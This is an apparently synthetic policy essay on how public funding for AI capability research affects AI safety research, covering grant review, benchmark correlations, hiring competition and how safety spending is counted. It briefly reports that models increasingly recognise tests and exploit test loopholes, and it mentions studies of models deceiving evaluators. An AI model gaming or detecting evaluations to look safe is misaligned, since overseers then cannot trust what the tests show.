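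The evidence on how peer review treats risky projects is better. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. On each of their four measures of risk, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points. The gap was 6.9 points when they measured risk by how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. If AI funders behave similarly, a capability researcher who switches to safety would face some penalty. At the NIH, the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators, and safety research, as a young field, may have many of them.

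However, novel research had higher renewal rates than less novel research, so safety research shouldn't suffer just for being new. The study is observational and covers only medical research that NIH had already chosen to fund once. Azoulay and Greenblatt think their estimates are a lower bound, since reviewers may have rejected the riskiest proposals at the start.

### How visible safety results are

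All of this matters only if safety research has fewer results to show, and much of it has plenty. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 technical safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about interpretability and nine about safety evaluations. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability is especially suited to universities, because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models and can publish what they find. A university team working on interpretability could therefore build a publication record much as a capability team does.

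The largest group, 31 papers, was about training models with human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Only one paper was about "model organisms", simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behavior that researchers create to study it. Two were about designing systems to be safe from the start, and none were about the risks of many AI systems interacting. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to work on these three topics, so progress might depend on governments, charities and universities. Companies' priorities may have changed since then.

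Researchers and companies deliberately leave some safety results unpublished. A new way to break a model's safeguards makes a striking paper, but it can also help attackers, so researchers may keep the details private. Companies may also hold back safety methods that would help competitors build better products. Withholding results may not be a problem for a government lab with a security-cleared audience, but it will be for a university team that needs publications for its next proposal.

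Evaluations attract attention when they find something worrying, and sometimes when they are inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations, so people who test AI systems have a wider audience than many scientists do.

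Reassuring results are harder to present. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become more difficult, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model attempts a cyberattack during a test, the finding is fairly clear, but a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognized the test. A team with two years of reassuring results may therefore have done excellent work and still struggle to convince a reviewer that it found anything.

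### Safety scores that follow capability

Benchmarks could help safety researchers compete by giving them a number to show, but *Safetywashing* found that some safety benchmarks overlap with capability much more than others. It combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one score, then measured how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. These are some of the results for chat models.

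| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answering expert questions, for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating people equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | TAP | −0.43 |
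| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked model capability. This could distort funding within safety research. As models get stronger, a team working on misconceptions will see its scores rise, while a team working on sycophancy will see them fall. If each new model does 5 points worse on sycophancy and the team's method recovers those 5 points, its published score stays flat and the project looks like a failure. A careful reviewer would compare the same model with and without the method, but *Safetywashing* warns that researchers have often ignored rules of this kind.

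The problem resembles the teacher's bonus, except that the measurable and less measurable tasks are both safety research. Funders who reward rising scores could increase the safety budget and still mostly support work that larger models would have made unnecessary. *Safetywashing* also suggests that some researchers describe capability research as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. They would have reason to do this only if a safety label helps with at least some funders.

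Later studies suggest that the overlap depends heavily on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its safety. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, more capable models were generally safer, though still far from reliable.

The scoring method can matter as much as the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' behavior are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that models recognized as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get an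 F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on R-Judge and two other agent-safety benchmarks, and each benchmark ranked the models differently. The benchmarks test different things, so this doesn't make any of them wrong, but a reviewer who sees one high safety score in a proposal learns much less than the word "safety" suggests. An early comparison of seven models suggested that models that did well on one benchmark did badly on another (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the relationship disappeared (0.02), so a pilot study of the size that many applicants could afford would have been misleading.

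### Paying to keep tests useful

Tests of AI systems also become less useful over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains that a question helps to compare models only if some of them get it right and others get it wrong. As models improve, only the hardest questions still separate the best systems. SuperGLUE, a language test designed to be difficult, lasted about 18 months before models beat the human score. Questions also lose value when they leak into training data or when developers tune their models to the test.

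Replacing evaluation tests takes people who know a subject deeply and understand how AI systems fail. Esposito and Zhang looked at pay for more than 1,000 professionals on a platform for AI training and evaluation work. Workers' premium over their normal pay was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This fits the idea that expert judgment is scarce, but it doesn't show how fast the cost of a good test rises as AI models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume in their own model that this cost rises faster and faster.

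A widely used test is also a public good. One lab's use of it doesn't stop another lab from using it, and regulators and customers benefit from the results without paying. Suppose spending another $1 million on a test would bring society $3 million in benefits, but the organization that makes the test would receive only 20% of them, or $600,000. The organization won't do the work because it would lose money. Esposito and Zhang express this by multiplying the benefit of a better test by the fraction its maker captures. As long as that fraction is below 1, private organizations invest too little.

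AI companies have reasons to pay for some tests, since they need to know whether their products work. Delaney and colleagues didn't list evaluation among the topics companies were likely to neglect. But a company gains most from tests that make its models look good, and Esposito and Zhang expect firms to try to influence which questions a benchmark includes. Public money is most useful for independent tests that companies have little reason to fund.

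Such tests fit poorly into ordinary grant competitions. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how the test's makers wrote and checked them. Reviewers would then have to trust a team's best work without seeing it, which favors testers who already have a good reputation. The team would also need repeated funding to write new questions. A request to update a three-year-old test may look less exciting than a proposal for a new one, even if regulators use the old test.

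## When funding one kind of research takes resources from another

A safety team that loses a funding competition may find money elsewhere, and the winners may train people who later join other safety teams. Safety research as a whole shrinks only if capability funding takes away resources the field would otherwise have had, such as money from a shared budget, researchers, computing power, or the support of private funders.

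### A shared budget

Funding capability research takes money from safety research if both draw on the same budget, the budget doesn't grow to compensate, and some of the money would otherwise have gone to safety. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, describe a similar conflict between basic and applied research. They think subsidies for basic research could stimulate applied research, but that at some point a government has to spend less on one to spend more on the other.

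Whether a program crowds out safety research depends partly on where its money would otherwise have gone. A large program, such as the $5 billion US commitment to AI for science, takes nothing from the safety budget if the money would otherwise have gone to physics. Safety's share of funding can also fall while the amount it receives rises. Suppose a legislature raises a research budget from $100 million to $150 million because of enthusiasm for AI, and the amount for safety goes from $5 million to $6 million. The safety share drops from 5% to 4%, but safety researchers have $1 million more than before.

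When other research displaces a safety project from a shared budget, even a short funding gap can do lasting damage. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) studied labs whose NIH grant renewals were delayed. These labs cut monthly spending by an average of more than 20% over the two years around the delay, and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to staff. Labs with other grants cut less, so a safety team that depends on one grant is probably more exposed than a large lab with several.

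### Hiring from the same pool

Even a safety program with a protected budget has to hire from the same pool of researchers as everyone else. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, and each costs $200,000 a year. A safety program with $20 million a year employs 100 of them, and capability programs with $180 million employ the other 900. The government then adds $40 million for capability research.

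If the number of researchers is fixed, employers bid salaries up to $240,000, which is the $240 million total divided among the same 1,000 people. The safety program can then afford only 83 researchers. The extra $40 million moves 17 people from the safety program to capability research and otherwise only raises pay. But if qualified newcomers will work for the old salary, the $40 million hires 200 of them and the safety program loses nobody.

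Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Economists describe them with the elasticity of supply, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. Total spending in the example has grown by a factor of 1.2, so if *ε* is constant, pay settles at

$200,000 × 1.2^(1/(1 + *ε*)).

| Elasticity of supply | Pay | All researchers | Safety researchers |
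|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (fixed number) | $240,000 | 1,000 | 83 |
| 0.14 | $234,700 | 1,023 | 85 |
| 1 | $219,100 | 1,095 | 91 |
| Unlimited | $200,000 | 1,200 | 100 |

If the number of researchers is fixed, the safety program would need about $4.4 million more to keep its 100 people, which includes the small further rise in pay caused by its own bidding. That is about a ninth of what the government added for capability research.

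The example leaves out companies. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 people at the same pay, and only the program's 100 work on safety. The extra $40 million then raises pay by 2%, and the safety program shrinks to 98 people. Almost everyone hired with the new money comes from other capability jobs. The United States may be closer to this case. Private investment in AI there exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, which is more than 30 times federal spending on non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025, although the private figure covers much more than research.

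Safety and capability researchers can also compete for computing power. Capability projects on a public supercomputer take hours away from safety teams only when the machine is full. Outside public facilities, researchers mostly rent computers, and heavy demand can raise the rent for everybody until suppliers build more.

### What happened to scientists' pay

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tested whether government research spending had raised pay in this way. He compared federal R&D spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

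Federal spending raised wages significantly, particularly in defense-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained. Wages did not rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, so a general rise in engineers' pay can't explain the result. But companies might also have wanted more aeronautical engineers at the same time for reasons unrelated to federal spending.

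Most R&D spending goes to salaries, so if pay rises, a bigger budget buys less extra research than it seems to. Goolsbee calculated that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Firms without federal money would also have to pay their engineers more, and Goolsbee concluded that they would do less research as a result. He inferred this from wages and did not count canceled projects. A university AI safety lab could be in the same position if a capability program tried to hire its engineers.

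More recent evidence also suggests that the supply of researchers responds weakly to money. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of US patents from 1970 to 2019, used stock prices to estimate what each inventor's patents were worth. It found that when the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors patenting there rose by only 0.14%. The response was 0.17% before 1996 and 0.07% afterward. If AI researchers responded this weakly to pay, the safety program in the example would keep 85 of its 100 people. But the value of a patent isn't a salary, and many AI researchers never apply for patents.

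The supply of scientists and engineers grows more over a longer period. Freeman and Salzman describe a cycle in which demand for engineers raises pay and attracts more students, who graduate years later, when demand may have changed. The number of working scientists in the United States rose from 788,000 in December 2020 to 941,000 in December 2024, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. That total covers all sciences, so it is weak evidence of how many people can run experiments on large AI models. Universities can also recruit abroad, which makes a national shortage less severe.

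In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) criticized American policy for subsidizing demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train enough of them. Universities did train more scientists when Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, but then the budget stopped growing. Adam Jaffe argues in *Double research funding?* that the surge ended up hurting life scientists. If a boom in capability grants ended as suddenly, safety labs that still had money might find it easier to hire for a while.

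### Changing topics is expensive

So far the example has assumed that researchers move easily between capability and safety work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get medical scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular subject and invites applications. Myers used software to measure how closely each invitation matched a scientist's earlier publications, then examined how the match and the money on offer affected who applied. The estimates also accounted for the number of competitors a scientist could expect.

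Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. This came to an extra $1 million a year in an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The change of topic is quite small: for someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing one against the monkey relative of HIV.

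Switching research topics may cost less in AI than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while someone who moves from training AI models to testing them can keep using much of the same hardware and software. But Myers also thinks scientists' preferences and specialized ways of thinking keep them from switching, and these probably matter in AI too.

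If switching fields were hard, safety research would be protected at first. If nobody could move between the two fields, the extra $40 million in the example would raise capability researchers' pay to about $244,000, and the safety program would still employ 100 people at $200,000. But it would also be hard to bring capability researchers into safety later. Students who haven't yet specialized can choose more freely, so a capability boom might harm safety research mostly by attracting people who would otherwise have entered it a few years later.

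Paying scientists to switch topics may still be good value. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. NIH staff said they used these grants to fill gaps in their portfolio, and a targeted program for neglected safety topics would have much the same purpose.

### Are safety researchers leaving for companies?

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) report in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* that the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Universities clearly have trouble keeping AI researchers, but these figures don't separate safety researchers from the rest or show whether public capability grants affected the change.

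Researchers who move to a company may still work on safety. All the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted came from companies. A tester who joins an AI developer can still find dangerous flaws in its models, perhaps with better access and more computing power than a university could offer. But the public loses some independent scrutiny, and other researchers can't see the results that the company keeps private.

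There is even less evidence on pay. Taufer and colleagues don't give salaries, and Goolsbee's data end in 1994. It would help to know what universities, government institutes and companies offer people with similar experience for safety and capability jobs. If safety salaries rose soon after a large public capability program started hiring, even at employers whose budgets hadn't changed, the program was probably recruiting from the same pool of people as safety employers.

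### When private funders withdraw

A foundation may stop funding a safety lab when the government offers the lab a grant. Suppose the foundation gives $6 million a year and stops when the government starts giving $10 million. Safety research gains only $4 million if the foundation spends its money on malaria instead, but the full $10 million if it moves the money to another safety lab. The withdrawal therefore reduces the gain to safety research only if the foundation would otherwise have kept paying and now spends the money outside safety.

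Public funding that follows capacity could make such withdrawals more common, because a lab with a long record probably appeals to donors too. David, Hall and Toole (1999) describe a similar risk in industrial research in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* Agencies under pressure to show high success rates may choose projects with good commercial prospects, which companies would have paid for anyway. If that happened with capability projects, the companies could spend the money they saved on anything, including safety.

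David and colleagues reviewed 35 years of studies on whether public R&D spending replaces private R&D. It did on balance in 11 of the 33 sets of results they compared. Replacement was much more common in studies of individual firms or smaller units (9 of 19) than of whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

The results for industries and countries may overstate how much public funding increases private research. Suppose the government's new projects raise engineers' pay by 10%, and companies respond by spending 5% more on research. They would be doing about 5% less research despite spending more. A scientific advance can also lead both governments and companies to spend more, even if neither influences the other. The estimates range from public money completely replacing private money to an extra private dollar for every public one, and David and colleagues doubt that a single general answer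 exists. Later studies have more often found that subsidies stimulate companies' own research.

These studies are mostly about companies and provide little evidence about charities. A company stays in a field as long as it expects to profit, while a foundation may choose a field because the government neglects it. Such a foundation would have good reason to leave once public money arrived, though it might stay to fund work the government avoids.

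### How capability research can help safety

Capability grants pay to train people whom safety labs can hire. A student who spends four years learning to train large models will know a lot about testing them. Research funded for other reasons can also prove useful for safety much later. Taufer and colleagues point out that NSF supported Andrew Barto's early research on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems through rewards. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models with human feedback, which is the most common topic in Delaney and colleagues' count.

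Capability programs can also pay for computers that safety researchers couldn't afford themselves. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to develop. Taufer and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need computing platforms like those companies use to run their best models, and that companies have little reason to provide access. They want Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to AI computing. If a government builds a $100 million cluster for scientific AI and reserves a tenth of the time for outside testers, those testers get computing time they probably wouldn't have had otherwise. Without the reservation, they may have to compete with capability projects for all their time on the cluster.

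Safety researchers also need models to study, and those who want to see how a model works inside generally need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Companies that offer a model only through an online service usually keep the weights secret. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analyzed 104,226 scientific papers that cited AI models between 2018 and 2025. Publicly funded papers were more likely to involve models with downloadable weights, as were papers whose authors had received hardware or supercomputer time. Papers supported by companies' cloud credits were less likely to do so.

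This suggests that public computing programs could be more useful to safety researchers than company credits, but the study covers all sciences and doesn't single out safety. Researchers who prefer open models may also be the ones who apply for public money. And open models were already the main model in about 83% of papers with no identified funder.

A capability grant might even keep a safety team together when the team's own funding is delayed. In Tham's study, other grants reduced the damage from a delayed one, so a lab that does both kinds of research could use its capability money to pay safety staff for a few months, if the grant's terms allowed it. But better models bring new safety problems, so a capability program could lead to more safety research and still leave more problems unsolved.

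### Complements or substitutes

Economists would call safety and capability research complements if more of one led to more of the other, and substitutes if more of one led to less of the other. Both budgets could rise in either case. For example, a government might spend more on both after the release of an impressive new chatbot, even though the two programs then compete for the same staff.

The result can also depend on which firms are compared. David and colleagues describe a 1957 study by Blank and Stigler of 1,564 American manufacturing firms. Firms with government research contracts had fewer scientists working on private projects, which suggested that public work was replacing private research. When Blank and Stigler left out firms that did no research, the pattern almost disappeared. Among firms with more than 5,000 employees, it reversed.

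Whether public funding appears to crowd out other research can also depend on how long a study runs. Public basic research led American drug companies to spend more on their own research six to eight years later, according to a study by Toole that David and colleagues discuss. A two-year study of AI funding might record the safety researchers who left for a capability project but miss the students the project trained.

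Researchers could compare universities that narrowly won a large capability grant with universities that narrowly missed one, tracking how many people at each worked on safety, where they had come from and what they earned. If the winners' safety groups soon shrank because their members had joined the new project, that would be evidence of substitution. Later growth in those groups from hiring the project's graduates and using its computers would suggest that the grant had helped.

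However, this comparison could miss effects that spread between universities. If the winners pushed up salaries everywhere, safety groups would shrink at the losing universities too, so comparing winners with losers would not show the full decline. If a winner hired safety researchers away from a loser, the grant would seem to have increased safety research even though the total hadn't changed.

Goolsbee's comparison of different kinds of engineers avoids some of these problems. A similar study of AI could compare interpretability research, which needs many of the same skills as capability research, with research on how institutions should oversee AI, which needs fewer. If interpretability teams lost staff to better-paid jobs after capability funding rose, but teams studying institutions didn't, competition for technical skills would be a likely explanation.

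## How to count the safety share of public AI spending

To find out whether capability programs draw money or staff away from safety research, we first need to know how much public money safety research gets. There is no official figure. Governments have trouble identifying even their total AI spending, and safety is a small part of it.

The European Union has no consistent way to label AI spending across its programs, according to *From Frameworks to Factories*, a report by Warso and Keseru (2026) for the think tank Open Future. The EU's main research program, Horizon Europe, funds AI under several headings, and its regional development funding has no code for AI. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended a common labeling system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, rejected the idea as too costly and burdensome, and the member states' governments backed the Commission.

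The United States does little better. SCSP (2024), a technology think tank, complains that nobody publishes standardized, timely and accurate figures for what Congress authorizes and appropriates for AI research. Late budgets and stopgap funding laws make the spending even harder to track, particularly for individual programs, where safety research would show up.

### From a list of awards to a percentage

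Without official labels, an analyst has to calculate the safety share from individual awards. That means collecting the awards, picking out those that concern AI, deciding which of those concern safety, choosing a total to divide by, and checking that the safety spending and the total cover the same years.

Even collecting the awards is difficult, because some money never becomes a grant. A count of research grants would miss CAISI's regular budget, for example. The quality of the records also depends on who manages the money. The European Commission publishes individual payments when it pays recipients directly, but a start-up it invests in through the European Innovation Council's fund appears in the public data only if the company agrees.

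The best-known attempt to pick out AI projects is *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* (Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues, 2021), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The team searched 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. They started with a list of AI terms from a medical index and an earlier paper. Software converted each term into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for terms used in similar ways. The team then added words from AI journals whose numbers were close to those of the listed terms, and removed the ones that were too ambiguous. They did the same with the funding databases, to catch terms that appear in project descriptions.

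A project counted as AI research if its abstract contained one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or at least two ambiguous ones. "Neural network" is ambiguous because it can also mean a network of brain cells. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* explains that the OECD can send the code to funders whose records are confidential, so that they can run it themselves.

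By this method, AI funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of that growth appears only because some databases lacked data for some years. Across the nine databases with a long enough common record, funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15% a year. Neither series is adjusted for inflation (Science|Business, *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence*, 2021).

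The 13 databases include those of NSF and NIH, but none from the US Departments of Defense and Energy or from China. The method also counts either all of a project's funding or none of it, so if a $2 million cancer study uses machine learning in a novel way for one of its analyses, all $2 million can count as AI research. The method provides no figure for safety. The OECD team sorted the projects into 21 topics under five themes, and the theme closest to safety combined social impact with education and training.

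A newer OECD method might help. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained a model on researchers' own judgments of how relevant their work was to the UN's development goals, then applied it to the OECD's funding data. Someone could train a similar model to recognize safety projects. But researchers who think a safety label helps them win grants might apply it too broadly, as *Safetywashing* suggests some already do.

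Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, covers more kinds of award. Its US figures combine grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals outside the usual procurement rules. It counts obligations, meaning money an agency has committed to pay, and only from the point when AI first appears in an award. But many contracts buy AI products instead of paying for research. For example, a tax office might license software to detect fraud.

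The AI Index leaves grants out of its European figures because it can't get consistent records of them. Grants make up more than three-quarters of its US total, so the European figures probably miss most public research money. Many European contracts also state only the maximum a government may spend. The US and European figures therefore aren't comparable, and Stanford HAI presents them separately. The AI Index also doesn't report safety spending separately.

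### Deciding what counts as safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found no accepted definition of AI safety to use in counting research papers, so it settled on its own: research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition includes robustness, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, testing, explainability and bias. It normally excludes most work on privacy, general improvements in accuracy, and the use of AI to prevent crime or detect cyberattacks.

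Under the rules for borderline cases, public policy research is less likely to qualify as safety research, so the count probably misses some oversight research. Articles that rely heavily on benchmark gains are also less likely to qualify, although these may be the safety projects that most easily impress reviewers.

Staff at the Observatory labeled a set of articles by hand. They then tested simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set for use on the whole collection.

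Safety projects are rare, so even a good classifier can get their share badly wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI projects, or 2%, are about safety. A classifier that catches 80% of the safety projects and wrongly flags 1% of the others will find 160 real ones and 98 false ones. The estimated share is then 2.6%, and more than a third of the flagged projects aren't about safety. An analyst can correct for this by reading a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged projects. Checking every large award by hand also makes sense, because one mislabeled $50 million research center would outweigh a hundred grants of $400,000.

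### One portfolio under three definitions

The definition of safety can affect the measured share more than the classifier does. The table shows an invented agency that spends $100 million on ten AI projects. The last three columns give the amount that counts as safety if the definition covers only risks from advanced models, if it covers all reliability and security of AI systems, and if it also covers fairness, privacy and AI used for defense.

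| Project | Cost ($ million) | Advanced models only | All reliability and security | Plus fairness, privacy and defense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Testing whether advanced models deceive evaluators | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding out how large language models plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helping self-driving cars see in bad weather | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Protecting hospital AI from tampered data | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
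| Reducing bias in loan decisions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Training models without exposing patient records | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Using AI to spot intruders in military networks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster methods of training models | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A model for designing new materials | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A model for forecasting the weather | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **3** | **12** | **31** |

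The safety share of the same spending is 3%, 12% or 31%, depending on which work counts as safety. The Observatory's definition would give 15%, because it includes work on bias but not on privacy or military networks.

The military project makes up more than a third of the broadest total. It uses AI to protect something else, and would do nothing to stop the AI itself from failing. A government could raise its broad share a lot by buying more such systems while spending nothing extra on controlling advanced models. The narrow definition, by contrast, will have left out useful work if methods for protecting hospital AI later turn out to protect advanced models too.

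Two of the ten projects concern advanced models, so the narrow share would be 20% if we counted projects, compared with 3% by spending.

### Choosing the total and the years

The choice of denominator can change the share just as much. Some people would say the materials, weather and military projects use AI but aren't research on AI. Without them, the invented agency spends $34 million on AI research. The narrow share then rises from 3% to 9%. The broad share rises from 31% to 56%, even though the military project no longer counts as safety spending either. If the agency instead keeps all three projects and also counts a new $100 million supercomputer as AI research, the narrow share falls to 1.5%.

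Real totals differ even more. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts public investment in AI across the EU at €69 billion in 2023, a broad measure that includes computer hardware, software, telecommunications equipment and staff. In 2018, the Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from two of its own programs, according to Warso and Keseru. A €50 million safety program would be 0.07% of the first figure and 5% of the second. The smaller figure is closer to the right total for studying how funders divide research money, because most of the €69 billion was never available to people writing research proposals.

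Matching the years mostly means deciding when to count the money. Say an agency with $200 million a year for AI research awards a single safety grant of $10 million over five years. If the analyst counts the whole grant when the agency signs the agreement, the safety share is 5% in the first year and zero for the next four. If the analyst spreads it evenly over the five years, the share is 1% every year. Either method can work if the analyst treats the other AI grants the same way. Fiscal years also differ between countries. The US government's starts in October and the British government's in April.

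### Counting papers instead

Spending data are so poor that people often cite the share of AI papers that are about safety instead. The usual figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of Chinese papers. The Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles worldwide from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, the Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The share was still about 2%, because the rest of AI research had grown too.

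The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024, and growth is measured over that period. The shares below are the country counts in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* divided by the Observatory's counts of all AI articles.

| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | Growth, safety | Growth, all AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
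| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Working back from each country's share of the world total gives about 56,000 safety articles among roughly 1.85 million AI articles, or 3%.

In the new data, American safety articles grew faster than American AI articles between 2019 and 2024, so the American safety share rose by about a fifth. Comparing the earlier figure of 5% with the new figure of 4.5% would wrongly suggest that it fell. The Chinese share roughly doubled over the same period.

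Changes in the data better explain the apparent fall. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition has more accurate information on where authors work and an expanded classification of research fields. The previous edition implied about 13,500 American safety articles (30% of 45,000). The new one dropped 2018 and added 2024, a much busier year for safety research, yet its total was below 12,000, so the decline can't be real. The data changes may also account for some of the worldwide rise from 2% to 3%.

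All these counts cover only articles with English titles or abstracts, which probably affects the figures for China most. They also leave out unpublished work, including much of what companies do.

Even a perfect count of papers wouldn't show how governments spend their money. Many papers have no public funding at all. Microsoft's researchers had a part in 326 of the safety articles. Papers also vary enormously in cost. If safety papers are a share *p* of all AI papers, and the average one costs *r* times as much public money as the average other AI paper, then

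safety share of spending = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

With the American figure of 4.5% for *p*, safety would receive 2.3% of the money if its papers cost half as much as others, and 12.4% if they cost three times as much. Nobody seems to have measured this cost ratio, *r*. A team that tests small models on rented computers may spend little, but one that needs its own copy of a very large model will spend a lot. Some evaluators write confidential reports for governments instead of papers, which adds to spending but not to *p*.

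Publication habits also affect the count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify AI companies' publications by title. It recommends discounting the gap in safety share between Google DeepMind and its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index isn't the same as featuring a post on a company's front page. It suggests that DeepMind's share is closer to the share of researchers' time spent on safety.

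### Common counting errors

Many published comparisons go wrong after the classifying is done, when someone divides one number by another of a different kind.

One common error is to compare announced funding with actual spending. A government might announce €50 million for AI safety over five years but pay out only €4 million in the first year, while spending €100 million on all AI research that year. Dividing the announcement by that year's spending gives a safety share of 50%, when the true share is 4%. The EU's plan to "mobilize" €200 billion for AI is an announced target, and €150 billion of it consists of pledges from companies and investors. Warso and Keseru also warn against treating legal ceilings as spending. The EU can contribute up to €4.12 billion to its supercomputing partnership, but that is a limit for the whole partnership, not a payment for the giant AI computing centers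 it plans to build.

Some spending totals count the same money twice. Years later, a new strategy presented the Commission's 2018 goal of €1 billion a year for AI as a new milestone, with money from the same programs. The supercomputing partnership gets much of its budget from Horizon Europe and other EU programs, so adding its budget to theirs inflates the AI total and makes the safety share look too small.

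People also compare totals for several years with totals for one. The Stanford HAI report's highlights compare about $20.4 billion of US public spending over 12 years with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone, which makes private investment look 14 times as large. It was almost 50 times as large as public spending in 2024, which was about $5.9 billion. The mismatch makes this gap look smaller than it is, but it could as easily exaggerate a gap, for instance if someone compared one year of safety grants with a ten-year computing program.

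Comparing a government's safety budget with private investment in AI is misleading even when the years match, because much of that investment isn't for research. A $10 million safety program is about 0.003% of $285.9 billion in private investment, but so is a $10 million capability program, so the comparison doesn't show how governments choose between them. Figures for companies' spending on their own safety research would be more useful, since that spending affects how much is left for governments to do, but companies rarely disclose their AI spending in that much detail.

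## What the United States spends

CSIS puts US government spending on non-defense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. Safety funding is easiest to find at NIST, because Congress sets a minimum for the agency's AI work. That minimum is less than 2% of CSIS's total. The true safety share is probably higher, because NSF and the Defense Department also pay for safety research, but adding it up would mean identifying it among thousands of grants and contracts.

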